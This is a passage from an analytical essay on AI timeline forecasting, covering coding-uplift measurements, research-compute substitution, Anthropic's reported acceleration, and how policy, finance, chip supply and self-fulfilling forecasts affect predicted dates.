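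This is partly because short-range and long-range questions test different things. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for a steady trend, if a forecaster has a five-year record, noise accounts for 83% of the expected squared error one year ahead but only 17% of it 25 years ahead. A one-year score therefore mostly measures luck, while the accuracy of a forecast for 2050 depends mainly on getting the growth rate right. Scores from many separate years would average out the luck, but AI forecasters have only a few.

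People can also agree about next year but disagree about later years. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI differ mainly because Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of progress towards it. Both could predict next year's scores equally well, and by Bayes' rule those scores would then leave the relative odds of their views unchanged, however accurate the predictions were. A question on which they expect different answers, such as how much work companies hand over to AI, would be more informative.

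A forecaster might instead use the record to move every date in the surveys earlier. The case for this is strongest for abilities that a computer can check, where forecasts underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and the Millennium questions. Bio Anchors also underestimated progress. But AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred, and participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated both progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Forecasts of milestones that depend on robots, adoption or work that is hard to score have barely been tested. It would be reasonable to give early dates more weight than the surveys do for mathematics and programming, but much less reasonable to shift the date for full automation by the same amount.

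Extrapolating a simple trend can produce an accurate forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that language models' Brier scores on the forecasting test ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. From that trend, it projected that the models would match top human forecasters in around a year. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The projection worked because the models had only a small gap to close on a measure that had been improving steadily, and the trend continued.

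The next results from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the two forecasts will score almost equally well, because the groups gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 91%.

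## Which disagreements could be settled by measurement now?

Forecasters learn most from questions on which the two sides of a dispute expect different answers. Some of these could be answered now, because someone could run the study with today's AIs or a company already has the answer in its records.

### How much does AI speed up programmers?

Coding uplift was 1.04× to 1.2× in METR's experiment, but averaged 4× in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026. The experiment began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study. They listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and they recorded how long each took. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speed-up of 1/0.82, or about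 1.2×. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, a speed-up of about 1.04×.

Anthropic's survey asked staff to estimate the effect of AI on their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4× increase would make the company as happy with its current AIs as with no AI and staff who worked four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. This is very unlikely, according to the post.

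Chance can't explain the gap between the two results. If METR's interval for the ten returning developers is the usual 95% range, the estimate's standard error is about 0.14 on a logarithmic scale. The distance from 1.2× to 4× on that scale is 1.2, or more than eight standard errors. A larger sample would therefore add little, and the difference must come from how the two studies worked.

METR's main worry is selection, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The table shows how much uplift this could hide if AI speeds up the submitted tasks 1.2-fold and the withheld ones tenfold.

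| Share of the work withheld, in hours by hand | True uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2× |
| 20% | 1.5× |
| 50% | 2.1× |
| 80% | 4.1× |

Developers would have had to withhold four-fifths of their work to hide a fourfold uplift, and METR thinks that this selection affected only a minority of tasks. The experiment also missed people who refused to take part, and those people may gain the most from AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

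The AIs also improved between the two measurements. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25× seven months before they gave 4×, and the earlier figure is close to METR's result for roughly the same period. So a good part of the disagreement may come from a real change in uplift within a year.

Staff probably overestimate AI's effect too. In METR's first study, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%, so they overstated its effect by a factor of roughly 1.4. Correcting for the same error would reduce 4× to 2.8×, although some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, which would not apply at Anthropic. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

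### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's code output offers a check on both figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output, but the post is a personal view that others at METR disagree with.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI has sped up nothing else. In the simplest economic model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of all other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa also tried models in which extra code replaces other work more easily or less easily, and the answer stayed between about 2.75× and 2.9×.

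The speed-up per hour of coding is much less certain, at about 5× if code easily replaces other work and 23× if it hardly does. Researchers would spend 83% of their time coding in the first case and 17% in the second, because people move towards faster work only when more of it is useful. A few dozen Anthropic researchers could narrow that range by recording how they spend their time for a month.

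But lines of code are a poor measure of value. In METR's first study, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same task when they could use AI. If that is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, and gets an overall uplift of 1.8× to 2.1×. Some of the new code may also have little value, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×.

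METR (2026) tried to address this in a later survey by asking about value and speed separately. A programmer who uses AI to build in one hour something that would have taken 20 hours has a speed-up of 20×, but there is no gain in value if the result was worth only an hour of ordinary work. The average speed-up over tasks like these can reach 4× while the company's progress speeds up much less.

### A better experiment

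In a better study, a company that finishes a new model could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams right away and to the other half a few weeks later. Engineers would keep the AI tools they already had, so fewer would refuse to take part. Before learning which group it was in, each team would list its planned work, with a value for each item. Reviewers who didn't know which group a team was in would then judge what it had finished, counting abandoned items as unfinished. Measuring output by team would also avoid a problem METR had with engineers who run several AI agents at once and can't say how long any one task took.

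This design measures how much each new model adds, which is the growth rate that uplift-based timeline models take as an input. It doesn't measure the total uplift over working by hand. To measure that, METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or giving every participant the same fixed tasks. The sample for this design need not be huge, because a study with a standard error like that of METR's ten returning developers could easily tell 2× from 4×. However, assigning whole teams gives less precision than assigning single tasks. Teams also share code, so the group without the new model would benefit a little from it, and the study would somewhat understate the gain.

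### Can more research labour replace chips?

Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Measuring uplift precisely would not by itself settle their dispute, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers may just wait longer for chips. Patel reports that Erdil expects AIs in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Checking those predictions will do little to show which of the two is right, since anyone who expects superintelligence next year expects them as well.

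Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's side. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but expects superintelligence by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is better evidence about the quality of AI's ideas than about the need for chips, because a mathematician can prove a theorem without running an experiment on thousands of processors.

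Economists call the quantity at issue the elasticity of substitution. It measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes are useless alone, while butter and margarine have a high one. Let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity between research labour and experiment compute, and suppose that AI multiplies labour by g while compute stays fixed. A standard model gives

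speed-up = (0.55 × gʳ + 0.45)^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε

The weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute come from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed them for the case ε = 1, where the formula reduces to g^0.55. The next table also uses them for other elasticities.

| Elasticity (ε) | Labour × 4 | Labour × 30 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 2.1× | 2.2× |
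| 0.8 | 2.0× | 4.5× | 24× |
| 1 | 2.1× | 6.5× | No limit |

When ε is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed-up, however many AI researchers a company runs. But the last three rows differ little at the levels of uplift now in dispute. Most of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about levels of uplift for which there are no data yet.

Present data can still rule out the lowest elasticities. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this excludes the strong bottlenecks that some economists have defended, but not bottlenecks that appear a bit later. The table supports this, since an elasticity of 0.2 could never double the pace of progress. An elasticity of 0.5 could, but only with 11 times the labour, nearly three times what Anthropic's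 staff reported. With an elasticity of 1, 3.5 times the labour is enough.

The argument weakens if AI caused less of the acceleration. Tadepalli's earlier estimate attributed at most 1.6× to AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, a labour uplift of only 3.1× would produce that, and an uplift of that size is quite plausible. A good measurement of uplift would therefore also narrow the range for ε.

Anthropic's statements from the spring are hard to reconcile for the same reason. According to Kwa, the company said in April that the overall speed-up from AI was "well short" of a doubling, at about the time its staff were reporting 4×. Greenblatt's formula converts 4× into an overall speed-up of 2.1×. Either the staff had overestimated, which seems likely, or compute was limiting research more than the formula predicts.

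Better judgment can also speed up research without new chips. If AIs chose experiments so well that a team needed only half as much compute to learn the same things, and compute enters research with a weight of 0.45, research would go about 1.4× as fast. An evaluator could test for such a gain by giving AIs and human experts the same research problems and measuring how much compute each needed to solve them.

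This kind of gain may have a limit. Davidson points out that the benefits of some algorithms may appear only at large scale, so even good judgment on small experiments would not reveal them. METR saw no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic, which counts somewhat against such a limit.

An AI company could measure ε directly by giving research teams randomly chosen budgets of chips and AI agents and comparing their progress towards the same goal, such as training a small model to a given score with fewer operations. Four times the agents should speed a team up 2.1× if ε is 1 and 1.7× if ε is 0.5, a difference that ordinary variation between teams could hide. With ten times the agents, the speedups should be 3.5× and 2.0×. The experiment therefore needs large differences in labour, which companies could not arrange with human researchers but can with AI agents.

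Even that would show the elasticity only at ten times today's labour. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard the point at which frictions will slow AI-driven research as unknown, and recommend tracking research automation quantitatively from now on. If companies repeated the budget experiment every few months, they would see the elasticity falling before the effect showed up in their models. They still could not measure the elasticity at a thousand times today's labour.

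### Why did Anthropic speed up?

Much of this argument depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

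The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1× to 2.9×, and including models from all developers gives 1.4×. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

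The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of short posts. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a similar amount. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

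If a single gain from reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, its trend line should be steeper but still straight, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make the line curve upwards. OpenAI's engineers also use coding agents, so if agents are the cause, OpenAI's models should show a second acceleration.

Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a break in Anthropic's loss curve in late 2025 would mean that reinforcement learning was not the full explanation. An unbroken curve would fit nostalgebraist's account but not prove it, because AI assistance might have helped mostly with the later stages of training. If Anthropic disclosed when it scaled up reinforcement learning and by how much, that would test the explanation far better than another year of benchmark scores.

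Experiment compute is another candidate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But a company can train its models with the same compute as before and still give its researchers many more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that if Anthropic expanded experiment compute in step with AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under 50%.

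Greenblatt's weights show why the share falls so far. If AI multiplies labour by g and the company raises experiment compute by the same factor, progress speeds up by g^0.55 × g^0.45 = g. Labour accounts for 55% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Part of this dispute is about what to count as AI's effect. If Anthropic bought more chips for its researchers because AI had made them more productive, a forecaster may fairly attribute the whole effect to AI. Separating the contribution of chips from that of labour still matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that needs a matching rise in chips will slow when chips run short, while one that comes from labour alone may not. A quarterly record of Anthropic's experiment compute since 2024 would show how much of the acceleration came from each.

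### Facts that outsiders can't see

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's own reports illustrate the difference access makes. Its public risk report of August 2026 described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but short of a doubling. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report's central estimate was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

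The public sentence was accurate, but someone who read only that could reasonably have guessed 1.5× rather than 1.97×. Over twelve months, that difference amounts to nearly half a year of a company's progress at the old rate. An outsider's forecast would have been wrong by that much even though the 1.97× figure already existed.

It could affect policy as well. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed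 their early-warning threshold. More disclosure would not have removed all doubt, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above two. In a securities filing in the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold.

Training compute is a simpler case, since a company knows how many operations it used. Outsiders had been guessing, usually too high, until Kaplan corrected them by stating that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) passes on a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, since the statement doesn't cover all of them.

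How much this changes an outsider's view of algorithmic progress depends on which estimates were too high. As an invented example, suppose a company releases two models a year apart, and the second performs as if it had ten times the effective compute of the first.

| Case | First model | Second model | Growth in training compute | Growth due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' estimates | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4× | 2.5× |
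| Both estimates four times too high | 0.25 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 4× | 2.5× |
| Only the second four times too high | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None | 10× |

A constant error doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, but an error that has increased over time can hide most of the algorithmic progress. Outsiders need figures for individual models to tell the last two rows apart. Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent gains, which points towards the last row. This seems to support Kokotajlo, because a software-only singularity requires software progress without larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and if experiments use that compute, Erdil's doubts remain.

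Without such figures, outsiders rely on what companies publish for other reasons, such as revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google and finds that it grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8× in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a steady 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic at a steady 10×, so growth in the total rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company changes pace. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total, and the combined revenue figures can't answer that.

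Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, which is a fair reason to withhold a new training method but a weaker reason to withhold old aggregate data. Competitors would probably learn little now from the dates when Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning in 2025, or from how it split its chips between training and experiments in each quarter of that year. Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of its compute allocation, one of three measurements it proposes for all leading companies. Extending the snapshot to earlier periods would let outsiders test both Tadepalli's explanation and nostalgebraist's without Anthropic having to run any new experiments.

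## Which parts of the future depend on events and choices still to come?

A forecast of AI progress depends on next year's discoveries, laws and share prices, and each could move a date by anything from a few days to more than a decade. Nobody has records of these yet, whereas Anthropic could publish its old compute records at any time.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. He summarised the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, an attack on theories that claim to have found the laws of history. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) presents the argument that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know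 tomorrow". McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

Popper limited his conclusion to developments "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* AI progress is one of these developments, since much of it consists of new knowledge about how to train models.

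However, a forecaster can predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing its content. For example, Demis Hassabis's estimate of when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved was off by only about two months.

Overall progress can also be steady even when individual discoveries are not. Genewein and colleagues note that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year over the last decade. They attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small improvements.

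Yearly progress is easier to predict when it comes from many small, independent discoveries than from a few large ones, even if nobody can name the discoveries in advance. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold in a typical year through about 100 small discoveries, each worth 1.1%, which arrive independently at random times. There will usually be between 90 and 110 discoveries in a year, for a gain of 2.7× to 3.3×. If the same average progress came from about two large discoveries a year, each worth 1.7×, a year with one would bring a 1.7× gain and a year with three would bring 5.2×. About one year in seven would have no discoveries.

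The reply is weaker when a discovery changes the trend itself, as reasoning models did around 2024. Genewein and colleagues give the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, as an example of a rare breakthrough. If discoveries of that size come about once every seven years, the chance of another within three years is roughly 35%. That rate is estimated from only two events, and it doesn't predict how fast progress will be after the next one. AI that does research could also change how often discoveries arrive. Forecasters can therefore extend a trend by a year or two despite Popper's argument, but the argument is a good reason to give wide ranges over periods long enough for the trend to change.

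### A single delay or a slower pace

The effect of an event or choice on AI progress depends on whether it causes a one-time setback or a lasting slowdown. In METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), halving AI's current time horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the time the horizon takes to double would delay it by 4.8 years.

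Those figures assumed a seven-month doubling time and a much lower starting point than today's. If the time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, halving the starting level delays every milestone by 3.6 months. Doubling the doubling time delays a one-month time horizon by about 7 months and a time horizon of one working year by about 20 months. A lasting slowdown therefore still matters more than a one-time setback, but the difference is smaller for nearer milestones.

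### Policy

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate progress, and that the world lacks the tools to slow that progress. The statement does not itself slow AI development, but it makes a later slowdown somewhat more likely.

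At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation requiring a company that trains a much stronger model to wait before using it to improve future models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment.

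Two estimates of the effect appeared within days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows their median results.

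| Wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already available, which is only slightly weaker. The later milestones slip by more than one waiting period, probably because every new model has to wait before it can help build its successor. That the estimates agree is only weak evidence that either is right, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model and share its errors.

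Other measures would delay AI progress by very different amounts. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland's modelling suggests this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international agreement that holds off superintelligence until 2040. That scenario is a recommendation, so 2040 is a target, not a forecast of what governments will do.

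The open policy question is therefore mostly which measure governments will choose, if any. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and thinks that a slowdown of many years would need China's agreement because the US lead is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. More data on AI progress could change these views, but it can't show which measure governments will choose, because they haven't decided yet.

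### Money

The autumn fall in AI shares could slow progress by making new data centres harder to finance. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of slower growth in compute using OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the trend, their forecast for a one-month time horizon moved from 2029 to 2033 at a 50% success rate, and seven years later at 80%. Higher targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

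The dates are now too late, since AI already completes tasks that take a person a working week, but the method still works from the new starting point. The next table assumes that compute's growth rate halves at some point and that the time horizon's growth rate halves with it.

| When compute growth halves | Delay to a working-year time horizon (20 months away on trend) | Delay to a ten-year time horizon (32 months away on trend) |
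|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 months | 32 months |
| In one year | 8 months | 20 months |
| In two years | None | 8 months |

Companies will probably finish most of the data centres they are already building, so the lower rows are more realistic for a fall in share prices that began this autumn. In that case, a financial slump would hardly affect the near-term milestones that Kokotajlo and his colleagues focus on, but it could delay distant ones by a year or more.

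Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption behind this calculation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the models share training methods but differ in size. Time horizon grew in proportion to compute over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The evidence is consistent with the theory but not decisive. The delays would be shorter if AIs do more of the research, or if companies put more effort into algorithms to make up for scarce chips.

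### Chips, export controls and conflict

A war or blockade around Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, could cut supply much faster than a fall in share prices would. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend planning for early AGI as defence planners do for a Taiwan crisis, which they prepare for even if they think it unlikely. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction.

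By Epoch AI's latest figure, the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year. If deliveries stopped for a year, the world would then have about 38% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If growth returned to its old rate, computing power would stay a year behind permanently. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI milestones would also come about a year late. Destroyed factories could take several years to replace, which would lengthen the delay. But if a software-only singularity is possible, existing chips might be enough for rapid progress even during a long halt. Kokotajlo and Erdil would therefore probably disagree about how much a war would delay AI milestones, as well as about when they would arrive without one.

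Export controls mainly affect who reaches an AI milestone first. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the present American level in about 2.4 years. Weaker controls would shorten that time and let a Chinese company reach a given milestone sooner, but they would have much less effect on when any company in the world first reaches it.

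The controls could still affect that first date indirectly, by influencing whether the United States agrees to slow down. Parrack argues that it can do so without losing its real advantage, which is compute and not a research lead of a few months. Lifland measures the lead in time, finds it short, and concludes that a long slowdown needs an international deal. If export controls failed, Parrack's argument would be much weaker.

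### Models that companies hold back

A company can also delay a milestone by not releasing a model, but only if the milestone's definition requires public access. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as a commercially available system, so an unreleased model would not count. The Automated Coder milestone depends on what a company would choose for its own engineering, so an unreleased model could meet it. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model, and forecasters who follow only public releases will learn of such abilities late.

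The size of the delay depends on competitors. If one company holds back a model for a year and a rival releases an equally capable one after four months, the public milestone slips by only four months. Withholding the model may also reduce the company's revenue, leaving it less money for chips. Amodei's waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, since it restricts a company's research use of a new model but not, by itself, its sale to customers. A forecaster who hears that a company is "holding back" a model needs to know which use it has restricted.

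### Forecasts that change what happens

Some of these choices depend on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore later called his prediction about transistors "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace. The industry built its shared planning around the forecast. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may work the same way by attracting money and researchers.

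Forecasts can also fail because people act on them. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's prediction of a workers' revolution and change their practices to avoid one. AI forecasts are prompting similar reactions. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave AI's recent acceleration as one reason to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. If companies had believed him and paused, that might have made his prediction false.

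Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI would arrive at the start of 2027 if nobody reacted to forecasts. Governments delay it by six months for every year by which the leading forecast falls before 2032. If the leading forecast is 2027, they delay AGI by two and a half years, to mid-2029. If it is 2032, they do nothing, and AGI arrives in 2027. Both forecasts fail. Only a forecast F that satisfies

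F = 2027 + 0.5 × (2032 − F)

comes true once people have reacted to it. The solution is about September 2028. In reality nobody knows the strength of the reaction, which could also run the other way and speed AI up, so forecasters can't calculate such a date with any confidence.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by making its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible. Popper accepted this kind of prediction, in which certain developments follow if certain conditions hold. Before August 2026, the project had not decided whether its dates allowed for slowdowns, and some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none.

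Conditioning makes disagreements easier to understand. If two forecasters give the same conditional date but different overall dates, they must disagree about the chance or effect of a slowdown rather than about the technology. A conditional forecast also doesn't depend on how governments react to it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different policies as well, because decision-makers can't learn from a probability alone what their choices would achieve.

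But readers who need to plan for the future also need to know how likely the condition is to fail. If a substantial slowdown occurs, nobody can score the forecast. The condition is also vague in some cases. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a deliberate slowdown, although Lifland's estimates suggest that it is too small to matter much, and it is unclear how "technically feasible" applies if investors stop paying.

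A conditional forecast can also differ from a forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on a fast path, and governments slow it down with a probability of 60% on the fast path and 20% on the slow one. Then only a third of the futures without a slowdown are on the fast path (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4)). Someone who gives a forecast "if there is no slowdown" may be using this one-third, or may be keeping the original 50% and assuming that governments don't intervene. The AI Futures Project seems to mean the latter.

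A forecaster can get an overall forecast by weighting the probabilities for each case by the chance of that case. In this invented example, the chance of a slowdown is 40%.

| Milestone reached by the end of | No slowdown | Slowdown | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 5% | 26% |
| 2028 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 2035 | 90% | 70% | 82% |

The overall probability for 2028 is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. If the probabilities rise evenly between the rows, the median is mid-2028 without a slowdown, mid-2033 with one and the end of 2029 overall. Averaging the two medians with the same weights would give mid-2030, which is wrong because the median of a mixture is not generally the average of the medians. Lowering the chance of a slowdown to 20% moves the overall median to the end of 2028, and raising it to 60% moves it to the end of 2030, so changing this political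 judgment alone can shift the median by two years.

### How climate scientists divide the uncertainty

Climate scientists have a well-developed way of separating uncertainty about human choices from other uncertainty. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) analysed temperature predictions for this century from 15 climate models, each run with high, medium and low greenhouse gas emissions. They divided the uncertainty into the climate's natural variability, differences between models given the same emissions, and uncertainty about future emissions, which depend on human choices. Each source's share changes greatly with how far ahead the prediction is.

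| Decade ahead | Main source of uncertainty in regional temperature |
|---|---|
| First | Natural variability, at 40% to 60% in most regions |
| Fourth | Differences between models almost everywhere, at more than 70% near the poles |
| Ninth | Human choices over much of the globe, but differences between models near the poles |

In climate forecasts, human choices hardly affect warming for the first 30 years or so because the climate responds slowly to emissions. For the global average, total uncertainty as a fraction of the expected warming is smallest about 40 years ahead. At shorter lead times, natural fluctuations are large compared with the warming, and at longer ones the possible emission paths diverge.

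Hawkins and Sutton think better observations and theory could reduce the differences between models at every lead time. Better ocean measurements can reduce the uncertainty from natural variability for about a decade, but chaos prevents this further ahead. They conclude that most of the uncertainty for the next few decades is potentially reducible. It may still persist in practice, since estimates of how much the planet eventually warms from a given rise in greenhouse gases narrowed little between 1990 and 2009. Their method is also rough, because it uses only three emission paths and models that may not cover the full range of possible climates. How much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on what is being forecast. Hawkins found in *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change* that better models would reduce the total uncertainty more for temperature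 than for rainfall.

The closest AI counterpart to the climate split is the one Karger and colleagues made for economic forecasts. It separates uncertainty about which scenario of AI progress will occur from disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human choices. A split like the climate one would require running several timeline models with the same set of policies. The AI Futures Project's estimates include some policy runs, but from only one model.

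The law of total variance can illustrate such a split for the invented slowdown example. Whether a slowdown happens accounts for 15% of the variance in the forecast for 2027, 25% for both 2028 and 2030, and 7% for 2035. The share starts high because a decision to restrict AI research can take effect within months. It eventually falls because a slowdown only postpones the milestone, whereas different emission paths keep diverging. Differences between models probably matter more than the modest measures now under discussion. A 60- to 90-day wait moves the milestones by two to five months, while the AI Futures Project's redesign of its model moved them by three to five years.

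## How fast should the uncertainty shrink, and is it worth waiting?

The timing of AI milestones depends on events and choices, some of which become known each year, so a government that is unsure when to act could wait for a narrower forecast. Whether it should depends on how much the forecast is likely to narrow and what would be lost by waiting. Probability theory helps estimate the narrowing, because it limits how a rational forecaster's views can change.

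### Nobody can plan to change their mind

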